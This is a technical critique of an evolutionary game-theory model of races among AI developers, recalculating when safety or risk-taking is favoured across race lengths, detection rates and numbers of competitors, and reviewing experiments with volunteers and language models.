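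Counting payoffs per round is reasonable. *To Regulate or Not* follows the usual practice in repeated games of measuring a player's success by its average payoff per round. The average is also a good measure for developers that move straight from one race to the next. In 200 rounds, safe developers could complete two races and unsafe developers three. If each race offered a new prize of the same size, the unsafe developers would have a real advantage, provided that a disaster in one race didn't keep them out of the next. That condition is demanding, because many firms wouldn't survive losing everything they had gained.

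Total payoffs are a better measure when developers can win the prize only once. A firm that dominates the market for scan readers can't win the same market again 67 rounds later. Two firms that both skip tests share the same prize as two careful firms, but they get it earlier.

Getting the prize earlier is still worth something, but how much depends on how long a round lasts. Suppose the firms discount future income at 10% a year and skipping precautions brings the prize forward by 33 rounds. If a round lasts a week, the earlier prize is worth about 6% more and the collective threshold is about 0.06. If a round lasts a month, it is worth about 30% more and the threshold is about 0.23. Both thresholds are below the 0.33 that comes from averaging per round, and the threshold approaches zero as rounds get shorter.

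Related models mostly avoid rewarding speed for its own sake. Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race with no rounds. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the winner of that race benefits from winning only if it avoids disaster, and it gets no bonus for finishing early.

Fernández Domingos and Han designed a game for volunteers in which the race ends for both players after the same random number of rounds, so speed helps a player win but does not shorten the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game with language models as the players. Payoffs combine income from every round with a single prize of 100. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and a disaster can strike only a winner or a player who ties for first place.

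For that game, the two comparisons give a collective threshold of about 0.13 and a selection threshold of about 0.66. The game isn't a very short race, because its prize per round is less than three times the market income, but its selection threshold is still very close to the 2/3 predicted for total prizes. The small remaining innovation zone below 0.13 comes from the money developers save on precautions, not from finishing earlier.

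For a single prize, such as dominance of one market, I think total payoffs with a modest allowance for delay are the more convincing measure. That makes the innovation zone the least secure part of the short-race result. The selection threshold is more robust, since changing the measure only moves it from 0.78 to 0.67 at s = 1.5.

### More than two developers

*To Regulate or Not* also analyses races among N developers, where N is the number competing for one prize, not the size of the population they imitate. If all N are safe, they share the prize equally. Otherwise, only the unsafe developers share it. A CS developer switches to unsafe work as soon as anyone in its race has been unsafe, which is again too late to win.

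The collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/s. All-safe and all-unsafe groups both divide the prize by N, so N cancels out.

The selection threshold does change. With N developers, the test for risk dominance adds up each strategy's payoffs over every possible mix in the group. Safe developers win something only in the mix where all N are safe, and each then gets 1/N. Unsafe developers win in every mix that includes them, and each gets q divided by the number of unsafe developers. Their payoffs add up to q(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or $qH_N$, where $H_N$ is the sum of 1/i for i from 1 to N. Safety needs 1/N to be greater than $qH_N$, which gives

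$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{N H_N\, s}.$$

For two developers, $N H_N$ is 3 and the formula is the same as before. For five developers, $H_N$ is about 2.28 and the threshold at s = 1.5 is 0.94.

The replicator calculation extends in the same way. An all-safe population is stable if a safe developer's share, 1/N, exceeds the payoff q that a lone unsafe developer would earn, which requires $p_r$ > 1 − 1/(Ns). The table gives the results for s = 1.5. Its last column shows the share of developers that must already be safe for safety to spread when the disaster risk is 0.9.

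| Developers in the race | Selection threshold | All-safe stable above | Safe share needed at $p_r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.93 | safety never spreads |

The share needed rises so steeply because one unsafe competitor is enough to take the prize from every safe developer in the race. If 80% of developers are safe, a safe developer has an 80% chance of facing only safe rivals in a two-way race, but a 41% chance in a five-way race.

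*To Regulate or Not* says in its main text that the compliance zone disappears when more teams join the race. Under the paper's formula, the zone shrinks as the number of teams, N, increases, but vanishes only in the limit of infinite N. With five developers, it still covers disaster risks from 0.94 to 1, though few technologies are likely to be that dangerous to their makers. If total prizes are the right measure, the selection threshold for five developers is 0.91, so the effect of adding competitors doesn't depend on the reward for finishing early.

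Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five language models and found no steady change in unsafe choices as the group grew. This is weak evidence against the formula because the models made choices within individual races, while the formula describes a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation over many races.

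## Theory and simulation of long races

The prize adds almost nothing to the payoffs in a long race, so leaving it out simplifies them. With no detection and the usual values of b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, two safe developers each earn 1 per round, and two always unsafe (AU) developers each earn 2 × (1 − $p_r$). A conditionally safe (CS) developer earns about 2 per round against an AU rival, because the income it loses in the first round hardly affects its average.

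### Why speed drops out of the collective threshold

Two safe developers each earn b/2 − c per round. Two unsafe ones each earn $(1-p_{fo}^2)\,b/2$, and keep it with probability $1-p_r$. Developers therefore earn more when all are safe if

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{b-2c}{b\,(1-p_{fo}^2)}.$$

Without detection, this collective threshold is 2c/b, or 0.50, because precautions cost each safe firm half of its market income. If b is less than 2c, safe firms run at a loss and the threshold is above 1.

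The speed advantage s drops out of the formula because the market is worth b in each round however fast the developers work, and two equally fast firms split it evenly. Under the payoffs in *To Regulate or Not*, two unsafe firms therefore gain nothing from being fast. They do better than two safe firms only because they save money on precautions. The paper nevertheless equates unsafe behaviour in long races with "speedy innovation".

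In long races, the threshold varies with the probability of detection, $p_{fo}$, instead of with speed. If customers catch both firms working unsafely in the same round, they buy from neither, and both firms lose that round's income. When $p_{fo}$ is 0.5, this happens in a quarter of rounds and the collective threshold falls to 0.33. When $p_{fo}$ exceeds about 0.71, two safe firms earn more than two unsafe ones even if unsafe work never causes a disaster.

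### Which strategies imitation favours

The test for risk dominance is the same as in short races. With the round payoffs written as before, imitation favours always safe (AS) developers over AU developers when $\pi_{11} + \pi_{12}$ exceeds $(1-p_r)(\pi_{21} + \pi_{22})$, so the selection threshold for AS is

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{\pi_{11} + \pi_{12}}{\pi_{21} + \pi_{22}}.$$

This threshold is 0.64 without detection. It depends on speed, because a faster firm takes customers from a slower one, and it rises to 0.80 at s = 3. *To Regulate or Not* says in its discussion that speed has no influence on the zones in long races, but this is true only of the other two thresholds.

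For CS, the published payoffs give

$$p_r > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b-2c}{2b\,(1-p_{fo}^2)},$$

which is exactly half the collective threshold, or 0.25 without detection. The table shows how all three change with detection.

| Detection probability | Collective threshold | AS threshold | CS threshold (published payoffs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
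| 0.5 | 0.33 | favoured at any risk | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | safe preferred at any risk | favoured at any risk | favoured at any risk |

### The reversed dilemma

In a long race, the dilemma found in short races can be reversed. Without detection, when the disaster risk is between 0.25 and 0.50, imitation favours CS over AU even though the developers as a group would earn more if all were unsafe. At a risk of 0.4, for example, each developer would earn 1.2 per round if all were unsafe, compared with 1 if all were safe.

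*To Regulate or Not* concludes that policy in this zone should encourage risk-taking, partly by monitoring less. Cimpeanu and colleagues repeat this conclusion in their study of developers on networks, writing that this zone needs regulation to promote unsafe innovation instead of compliance.

The simulations use the same population and selection intensity as those for short races, but the race lasts a million rounds on average. At a disaster risk of 0.4, the long-run shares are:

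| Detection probability | AU | AS | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 51% | 49% |

When detection is rare, CS does much better than AS against an unsafe rival because it stops losing customers once it copies that rival. When detection is frequent, AS does better against an unsafe rival. It collects nearly the whole market and earns 2.76 per round, while CS, which has turned unsafe too, earns 0.38. AS and CS earn the same against each other, so the population drifts between them and their shares are almost equal.

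The first row may overstate how settled the safe outcome is. Under the published payoffs at 10% detection, AU and CS developers each do well when they are rare in a population of the other. The replicator equation therefore leads to a lasting mixture of about 80% CS and 20% AU. About 35% of developers in that mixture would be unsafe at any time, because CS developers are unsafe whenever their rival is. The simulations assume that developers try new strategies too rarely for such a mixture to last.

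### The missing disaster risk

The reversed dilemma at low detection depends on the published payoff to CS against AU, which leaves out the disaster risk. CS plays unsafe in all but the first of about 667,000 rounds, so under the model's rule for disasters its risk should be almost exactly $p_r$. The omission also explains why CS seems to do so well at 10% detection. At a disaster risk of 0.4, CS earns 1.98 per round against AU, but applying the risk would reduce this to 1.19.

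The results in the rest of this subsection are recalculations from the published model, with the disaster risk added to that entry. Imitation now favours CS over AU when

$$\pi_{11} + (1-p_r)\,\pi_{22} > 2\,(1-p_r)\,\pi_{22},$$

which reduces to $\pi_{11} > (1-p_r)\,\pi_{22}$. This is the condition for the collective threshold. The CS threshold therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.50 without detection, and the gap that produced the reversed dilemma closes. Imitation favours CS exactly when developers would earn more if all were safe.

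Adding the risk to the payoffs also changes the long-run shares a great deal. At a disaster risk of 0.4 and 10% detection, the fixation formulas with the published payoffs reproduce the simulated shares of 13% AU, 17% AS and 70% CS. With the risk added, they give about 73% AU, 7% AS and 20% CS. Most developers are then unsafe, which also earns them the most at this level of risk. Since imitation already leads to risk-taking, there is no reason to encourage more of it.

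Short and long races still differ after the correction. At a disaster risk of 0.6, unsafe developers take over the whole population in a short race. In a long race with 10% detection, the added risk raises their share from about 2% to about 16%, so safe strategies are still the most common.

Conditional safety also remains useful. *To Regulate or Not* argues that the threat of rivals turning unsafe confines unsafe development to lower levels of risk. It still does, but the effect is smaller. Without detection, CS is favoured above a risk of 0.50 and AS only above 0.64. Between those values, unconditionally safe developers face an ordinary dilemma that developers who retaliate can escape.

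CS can also spread when few developers use it. At a disaster risk of 0.6 and 10% detection, it earns more than AU once about 1% of developers use it. A single CS developer has roughly one chance in 75 of taking over an all-unsafe population of 100, slightly better than the one in 100 for a newcomer with no advantage. In the short race at a disaster risk of 0.9, a lone CS developer has about one chance in 1,600. Retaliation works better in the long race because losing one round forfeits only that round's income, whereas in the short race it forfeits the prize.

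### Does the losing firm have anything to lose?

One possible defence of the published entry is that only winners risk losing their gains, a rule Fernández Domingos and Han use in their experiment. In their analysis, a CS player facing an AU player stays half a step behind for the whole game and never risks a disaster. When the risk is high enough, staying behind is therefore safer than winning.

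That rule makes sense if the disaster comes from the final system, since only the firm that finishes would release it. It may also be reasonable when the prize is most of the money. In a long race, though, the losing firm has earned almost as much as the winner. Without detection or disasters, CS averages 2.00 per round and AU averages 2.015. If a firm that sells untested scan readers for hundreds of thousands of rounds can lose its market income in a disaster, it is hard to see why finishing half a step behind its rival should protect that income.

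The rule also has a strange effect on two unsafe rivals. If they tie, both face the full risk, but if one of them had worked safely in the first round, it would face none, even though its later products were just as dangerous. The defence seems to me a weak description of long races. A modeller could still adopt it, but would need to state that disasters come only from the final system and explain why the winner also loses all the income from its earlier products.

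### Disasters that also hurt the safe firm

The appendix to *To Regulate or Not* analyses disasters that damage the unsafe firm's rival as well. A fraction γ of the rival's income is lost when the unsafe firm has a disaster, so γ = 0 is the baseline model and γ = 1 means that the rival loses everything. The collective threshold stays the same and the CS threshold becomes

$$p_r > \frac{1}{2-\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{11}}{\pi_{22}}\right).$$

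Without detection, this is 0.25 at γ = 0, 0.33 at γ = 0.5 and 0.50 at γ = 1. When the damage is fully shared, the CS threshold equals the collective one and the reversed dilemma between them disappears.

The algebra is the same as in the correction above, because γ = 1 multiplies the income of CS against AU by $1-p_r$, but the reasons are different. In the appendix, CS loses its income because its rival had a disaster, and CS still bears no risk from its own unsafe work.

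The appendix concludes that sharing the damage improves welfare in long races because it lets developers take more of the risks that benefit them. This odd result comes from imitation. Developers copy whoever earns more, so a disaster that also hurts a safe rival makes safety look less successful by comparison. Without detection, fully sharing the damage raises the AS threshold from 0.64 to 0.74.

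The collective threshold also depends on who shares the damage. In the appendix, an unsafe firm's disaster hurts a safe rival but not another unsafe one. If instead two unsafe firms can each have a separate disaster, and either disaster wipes out both, each firm keeps its income with probability $(1-p_r)^2$. By the same calculation as before, the collective threshold without detection falls from 0.50 to 0.29, so unsafe development benefits the group over a smaller range of risks.

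*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm weighs its own future profits instead of copying whichever firm did better, so hurting a rival doesn't make recklessness look successful in the same way. The model can therefore be used to study when self-interested firms would slow down without government intervention.

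Another difference is that firms in that model lose only their future profits after a disaster, whereas in the evolutionary model they lose all their gains, including market income from hundreds of thousands of earlier rounds. A real company may have paid out most of that money long ago.

If a disaster is equally likely at any point in the race and costs a firm only its later income, an unsafe firm that has one loses half its income on average. The collective threshold without detection then doubles from 0.50 to 1, so two unsafe firms would earn more than two safe ones at any risk below 1, even though their products might do just as much harm to patients.

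Long races fall in the reversed dilemma only if unsafe work is very unlikely to cause a disaster in any one round, because the risk accumulates over many rounds. If each unsafe round carried one chance in 100,000 of a disaster, the risk over the whole race would be above 99.8%, and the developers would be well inside the compliance zone of the published model.

### Detection that pays the safe rival

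A reversed dilemma remains when detection is neither rare nor very common, and doesn't depend on the missing risk. At a detection probability of 0.5, imitation favours AS over AU at any disaster risk, but when that risk is below 0.33, developers earn more if all of them are unsafe.

Suppose the two scan-reader firms face a disaster risk of 0.25 and customers catch unsafe work half the time. The average payoffs per round, after allowing for disasters, are:

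| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | 0.9 | 1.125 |

Each firm earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does. But if both are safe, each earns 1, less than the 1.125 each would earn if both were unsafe. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which being safe is the equivalent of defecting.

It arises because customers who catch an unsafe firm take their business to its safe rival. Before allowing for disasters, a safe firm and an unsafe one together earn b − c = 3, and detection changes only how they divide it. The safe firm gets 0.6 and the unsafe firm 2.4 without detection, compared with 1.8 and 1.2 at 50% detection. A firm can therefore profit from precautions by winning its rival's customers. When both firms take precautions, neither wins customers from the other, but both still pay the cost.

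This version also holds when the population includes CS and CS is assigned its proper risk. With the same disaster risk of 0.25 and the standard simulation values, the recalculated long-run shares are about 8% AU, 64% AS and 28% CS. AU can sometimes replace CS, but AS then replaces AU much more easily.

In a reversed dilemma, imitation favours a safe strategy even though the group would earn more by being unsafe. This first happens with AS at a detection probability of about 18%, where its selection threshold drops below the collective threshold. Below that level, neither safe strategy produces a reversed dilemma once CS bears its disaster risk. The reversed dilemma ends at about 71% detection, where safety becomes better for the group at any risk.

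Detection at that level removes the conflict partly by reducing what unsafe firms earn. At a disaster risk of 0.25, two unsafe firms would each earn 1.5 per round with no detection and 0.29 with 90% detection. Two safe firms earn 1 in either case. *To Regulate or Not* also notes that strong detection removes the dilemma but lowers developers' welfare.

This outcome may not be a loss to society, because the calculation leaves out customers' benefit from getting a safe product. Customers in the model refuse an unsafe product when they find out about it, which suggests that they value safety. If a hospital avoids harm to patients because both firms tested their products, the "dilemma" may be good for everyone except the two firms.

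### Penalties that last

The appendix to *To Regulate or Not* also considers customers who avoid a detected firm for more than one round. If a detected firm loses its income for u rounds in total, the share of its market income that it keeps against a safe rival is

$$\frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=1}^{u}(1-p_{fo})^i.$$

With 10% detection, a firm keeps 90% of that income if the penalty lasts one round, about 59% if it lasts ten, and about 9% if it lasts 100. In a long race the penalty can last for very many rounds, so the share approaches zero even when detection is rare. According to the appendix, the outcome is then the same as if customers detected every unsafe round ($p_{fo}$ = 1). Unsafe developers earn almost nothing, safe developers take over the market, and the reversed dilemma disappears.

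The same penalties make no difference in a short race, because the unsafe firm still wins the prize. A lasting loss of reputation is therefore a strong deterrent only for firms that depend on their customers. It also works only if customers remember and can switch to a safe supplier.

### More than two developers

In a short race, extra competitors raise the selection threshold but leave the collective threshold alone. In a long race, the collective threshold rises as well. With N developers, *To Regulate or Not* gives it as

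$$p_r > 1 - \frac{b-Nc}{(1-p_{fo})\,b}.$$

When all N developers are safe, each gets b/N from the market and pays c for precautions, so all-safe development can be better for the group only if b is greater than Nc. With b = 4 and c = 1, safe developers make a small profit in a group of three, break even in a group of four and lose money in a group of five. The simulations with five developers therefore use b = 6.

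For b = 6, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Developers in the race | Collective threshold | AS threshold | CS threshold (published payoffs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Without detection, the collective threshold is Nc/b, while the published CS threshold is c/b for any number of developers. This difference explains why, in the published simulations, the reversed dilemma grows with N while the innovation zone hardly changes. But the payoffs for N developers also leave out the disaster risk for CS. Adding it raises the CS threshold to the collective threshold for any N, which removes the widening gap between them.

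The collective threshold rises because the market stays the same size as more firms enter it. Five firms share the same b as two, but each still pays the full cost of testing. If new firms brought new customers, so that b grew in proportion to N, the threshold would not change. Whether competition makes precautions unaffordable therefore depends on how much the market grows as firms enter, which could differ between medical scanning and other markets.

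The reversed dilemma remains in larger groups when unsafe behaviour can be detected. At $p_{fo}$ = 0.5 and b = 6, five developers would earn more if all were unsafe whenever the disaster risk is below 0.67, but imitation favours AS over AU at any risk.

Part of this comes from a shortcut in the calculation for N developers, where customers catch either all the unsafe firms in a round or none, so a lone safe firm often gets the whole market. The shortcut also means that setting N = 2 does not reproduce the earlier two-developer formula when there is detection. If customers instead catch each unsafe firm independently, as in the two-developer model, the recalculated AS threshold is about 0.51 and the collective threshold about 0.83. The reversed dilemma then covers disaster risks between these two thresholds, and below 0.51 imitation favours unsafe development over AS.

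## Where a short race becomes a long one

The formulas for short races leave out market income, and the formulas for long races leave out the prize. Races of middling length need both. The appendix to *To Regulate or Not* gives inequalities that keep both and so apply to a race of any length. Write R for the prize per round, B/W. Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{R/2 + \pi_{11}}{sR/2 + \pi_{22}},$$

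and imitation favours always safe (AS) over always unsafe (AU) developers when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{R/2 + \pi_{11} + \pi_{12}}{3sR/2 + \pi_{21} + \pi_{22}}.$$

For conditionally safe (CS) developers, the single safe round against an unsafe rival makes almost no difference in a race of 100 rounds or more. Without it, the published payoffs give the threshold on the left. The one on the right also applies the disaster risk to the CS developer's own unsafe rounds:

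$$1 - \frac{R/2 + \pi_{11} + \pi_{22}}{3sR/2 + 2\pi_{22}} \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{R/2 + \pi_{11}}{3sR/2 + \pi_{22}}$$

The table gives all four thresholds for the usual values (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000) with 10% detection.

| Rounds (W) | Prize per round (B/W) | Collective | AS | CS, published payoffs | CS, with disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
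| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Risks between a strategy's threshold and the collective threshold create an ordinary dilemma if the strategy's threshold is the higher of the two, and a reversed dilemma if it is the lower.

Most of the change happens between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated only races of 100 and a million rounds, which fall on either side of this range.

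Changing only the length of a race can put the same developers in three different situations. Suppose the disaster risk is 0.4 and CS earns its published payoffs. In races of up to about 2,700 rounds, the developers would earn more if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. From there to about 14,000 rounds, they earn more by being unsafe, and imitation favours unsafe development. In longer races, imitation favours CS, although the developers would earn more if all were unsafe. A regulator would have reason to enforce safety in the first case, do nothing in the second and encourage risk in the third. If the disaster risk is applied to CS, the third case never arises.

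*To Regulate or Not* says that the exact timing of the prize isn't crucial, only whether it will come early or late. That is fair for the top and bottom of the table, but in the middle, knowing only "early" or "late" could lead to the wrong policy.

At a disaster risk of 0.6, developers would earn more if all were safe, however long the race. W affects only whether imitation leads them to be safe. Under the published payoffs, which don't apply the disaster risk to CS, imitation favours CS over AU from about 2,900 rounds. Applying the risk to CS raises this threshold to about 19,000 rounds, so leaving it out makes the ordinary dilemma appear to end at far too short a race length.

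### The point where the dilemma reverses

The two regimes are distinguished by comparing B/W with b, and these quantities are equal at W = 2,500. The dilemma is still an ordinary one at that length, with a collective threshold of 0.40 and a published CS threshold of 0.62. It reverses only at about 9,300 rounds, when the CS threshold falls below the collective one and B/W is little more than a quarter of b.

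The reversal comes late because no developer receives the whole of b. Two safe firms each keep only 1 per round from a market worth 4, whereas an unsafe firm that beats a safe one gets the entire prize, and gets it sooner. At W = 2,500, winning adds 6 per round to the unsafe firm's income, before allowing for disasters.

According to the preprint, developers should be encouraged to take risks in races beyond about 10,000 rounds. This is close to the reversal point of 9,300 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds the dilemma has reversed only for disaster risks between 0.44 and 0.45. At 100,000 rounds, the range is 0.28 to 0.49. The threshold also depends on the prize, B, used in the simulations. If B were a million instead of 10,000, the reversal would come at about 930,000 rounds.

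With the disaster risk applied to CS, making the race longer at 10% detection narrows the ordinary dilemma but never reverses it. The formulas for the collective threshold and the corrected CS threshold are identical except that the prize term in the denominator is three times as large for CS, so the CS threshold is higher than the collective one as long as there is any prize. The AS threshold also stays above the collective one.

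More detection can still reverse it, because customers who catch an unsafe firm move to its safe rival. At 50% detection, the collective threshold is one third for a race of any length, and the AS threshold drops below it once W exceeds 10,000 rounds. At 30% detection, the AS threshold drops below the collective one only once W exceeds about 23,000. The preprint's figure is therefore right for AS at 50% detection, although it came from simulations at 10%.

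All these comparisons hold $p_r$ constant as the race gets longer. If each unsafe round instead carried a constant risk of about 0.8%, which adds up to a disaster risk of 0.4 when W is 100, the accumulated risk would pass the selection thresholds at about 300 rounds and reach 99% at 1,000. The dilemma would then end long before market income outweighed the prize, and it would never reverse.

### What a round measures

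A round has no fixed calendar length, so a modeller can count in quarters instead of months. W then falls to a third of its value, while b, c and the prize per round all triple. The thresholds don't change, because they depend on the ratio B/(Wb), the relative cost of precautions, the speed advantage and detection.

Wb is the total income that the market pays out during a race between safe developers, so the ratio compares the prize with that income. The prize is worth 25 times as much as the income in the 100-round race, equals it at W = 2,500, and is worth about 27% of it at 9,300 rounds.

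(A modeller still can't choose the length of a round quite freely. A CS developer needs one round to react to its rival, so longer rounds mean slower reactions. Payoffs per round also grow with the length of a round, which makes imitation follow them more closely unless the modeller reduces β to match.)

A race can therefore be short even when the prize is distant. Suppose hospitals spend 40 million a year on scan readers and a far better system is 20 years away. Firms will earn 800 million in total before then. If the final prize is worth 8 billion, it is 10 times those earnings, the same ratio as in a 250-round race with the values in the table. The firms then have a strong reason to cut corners now.

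If sales grow to an average of 1.6 billion a year, with the same prize and finish date, they total 32 billion. The ratio falls to 0.25, which puts the firms in the position of the 10,000-round race. Higher current revenue has moved them towards the long regime. But the prize might grow too. Hospitals that pay more for today's readers would probably pay more for a much better one, and if B rises in proportion to b, the ratio doesn't change.

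The table assumes that the cost of precautions, c, is always a quarter of b. If b rises from 4 to 40 in a 1,000-round race and c rises from 1 to 10, the thresholds become those of the 10,000-round race. If c stays at 1, the collective threshold falls from 0.37 to 0.12 and the AS threshold from 0.74 to 0.35. Safety is then better for the developers, and favoured by imitation, over a much wider range of risks. The dilemma that remains is the ordinary one, in which safety is better for the developers but imitation does not favour it. The cost of testing software need not rise with the number of customers, so growing revenue could make safety easier to sustain without creating a case for more risk.

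In The Next Web's *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (2022), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts call the two kinds of race "AI sprints" and "AI marathons". They advise regulators to estimate how long each race will last, and suggest that the races expected to end soonest are the most important to regulate. The two-developer simulations use the same prize and market income at every length, so the shortest race always has the highest ratio of prize to income. Real races differ in prize, income and length, so a regulator who ranked them by finish date could focus on a two-year race for a trivial prize and overlook the 20-year race for scan readers.

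### When developers disagree

*To Regulate or Not* reports that surveyed AI experts disagree widely about how far off supremacy is in different domains and regions. This disagreement has no effect in the baseline model, where developers copy one another based on what they actually earned. To study beliefs, a modeller has to add an assumption, for example that each firm chooses the option it expects to earn it the most.

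The following calculation makes that assumption. Two firms face a disaster risk of 0.6 and 10% detection. One of them, the optimist, thinks that the prize is 1,000 rounds away. The other, the sceptic, thinks that it is 100,000 rounds away. After allowing for disasters, they expect these payoffs per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist works safely | 6.00 | 0.84 |
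| Optimist works unsafely | 6.86 | 3.79 |
| Sceptic works safely | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Sceptic works unsafely | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The optimist expects to do better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, and the sceptic expects to do better by being safe. If the sceptic is right about the distance, the optimist's mistake lowers its own average payoff from 1.05 to 0.92 and lowers the sceptic's even more, from 1.05 to 0.84. The optimist still earns more than the sceptic, so a third firm that copied the more successful of the two would make the same mistake.

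If both firms are optimists and both are wrong, each earns 0.82, about 22% less than if both had been safe. They behave as if they were in a short race because they believe the prize is near, although it is far away. The opposite mistake can help them. If the prize is 1,000 rounds away but both firms think it is 100,000, both work safely and earn 6 each instead of 3.79. This lasts only until one of them learns the truth and sees that it could earn 6.86.

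The remark in *To Regulate or Not* that belief in a race may be enough rests on the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology, but the model doesn't include how belief affects behaviour. The preprint leaves for future work how rhetoric about the race, and about how close general AI is, might change the outcome. Under the model's rules, a false belief wouldn't last forever, because developers would see the true payoffs after enough races, but they have no earlier races to learn from when a prize can be won only once.

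Overestimating the prize, B, can do the same damage as underestimating the number of rounds, W. A firm that correctly expects 100,000 rounds but thinks the prize is worth 1,000,000 when it is worth 10,000 has the same expected payoffs as the optimist. Evidence that the finish is far away might not calm such a firm.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes beliefs of this kind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can pursue complex goals on their own over long periods. Many researchers and decision-makers expect AGI within ten years, and various actors have called for more investment and less concern about safety in order to build it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if every party placed enormous value on being first to superintelligence, the race would divert resources from safety research and leave the world less time for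 it. A belief about B would then shorten W. The evolutionary model rules out this feedback because it fixes W in advance. Both works argue that beliefs have these effects but do not measure their size.

The fear of coming second can matter even more if a disaster would hurt everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI, where a failure by either ruins both. Because each would suffer the same loss whoever deployed first, their timing depends on the difference between winning and losing, not on the size of the disaster. Tan argues that rivals who see losing as infinitely bad will drop their precautions. In the evolutionary model, a high enough disaster risk can still deter unsafe work, because the firm that causes the disaster bears the loss.

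A single firm may also be unsure how long the race will last. Suppose it gives equal odds to 1,000 and 100,000 rounds. The prize is then worth 10 or 0.1 per round, or 5.05 on average, about the same as in a race of 2,000 rounds. At a disaster risk of 0.6, the firm would expect to do better by being unsafe, just like the optimist. If it counts total payoffs instead of income per round, most of its expected income would come from the longer race, and it would do better to be safe against a safe rival. Uncertainty about the race's length therefore favours unsafe work mainly when firms care about income per round.

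People may also react to the uncertainty itself. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) reports an experiment in which games lasted ten rounds on average, but some had a more predictable end than others. In the most uncertain version, the game lasted at least six rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Uncertainty about the end made players reciprocate more and pushed groups towards opposite extremes. The race model can't reproduce this effect because its thresholds depend only on the average length. For the same reason, it can't reproduce how players in the race designed by Fernández Domingos and Han tended to cut corners when they fell behind.

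## Experiments with people and with language models

The results so far are calculations about developers who copy whoever earns more. Two experiments published in 2026 replaced those developers with players who made their own choices. Fernández Domingos and Han ran a version of the race with paid volunteers. Pham and colleagues, including both of them, then gave the same game to language models.

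### The race as a game for volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paired them at random. Each player played a company competing for technological supremacy and chose "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" in every round. The speeds and round payoffs were those given earlier for b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection. Players could see both companies' last moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

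The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth round and each later one it had a 20% chance of stopping, which gives nine rounds on average. The researchers told participants the average was ten, an arithmetic error they noticed only when they analysed the data. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

Disasters worked as in the baseline model, except that only a winner or a tied player could have one. The disaster risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Participants earned £2 per hundred points, plus a fixed £2 for finishing.

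Of the 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test five times. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round of each race onwards.

### Which zones the treatments fall in

The expected payoffs of always safe (AS) and always unsafe (AU) players follow directly from these rules. Two AS players share the prize and earn 1 point in each of nine rounds, or 50 + 9 = 59 points each. An AS player facing an AU player earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. If no disaster happens, an AU player earns 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 against AS and 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 against AU. Allowing for disasters gives these averages:

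| Disaster risk | AS against AS | AS against AU | AU against AS | AU against AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

These payoffs give the two thresholds mentioned earlier. Players earn more when both are safe if 59 > 68 × (1 − $p_r$), which holds when the disaster risk $p_r$ is above 0.13. Imitation favours AS over AU if 59 + 5.4 > (121.6 + 68) × (1 − $p_r$), which holds when $p_r$ is above 0.66. The 10% treatment is therefore in the innovation zone, the 60% treatment in the dilemma zone and the 90% treatment in the compliance zone.

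The supplement describes the rule for ties in two ways. In the instructions to participants and the payoff formulas, a tied player who has a disaster loses everything, but in one passage the player loses only its half of the prize. Under the second version, the thresholds would be 0.18 and 0.73, and each treatment would stay in the same zone.

If players were only AS or AU, the two riskier treatments should differ greatly. At a disaster risk of 60%, AS would spread only if more than about 68% of players were already AS, while at a risk of 90%, about 3% would be enough.

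### What participants chose

From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the disaster risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

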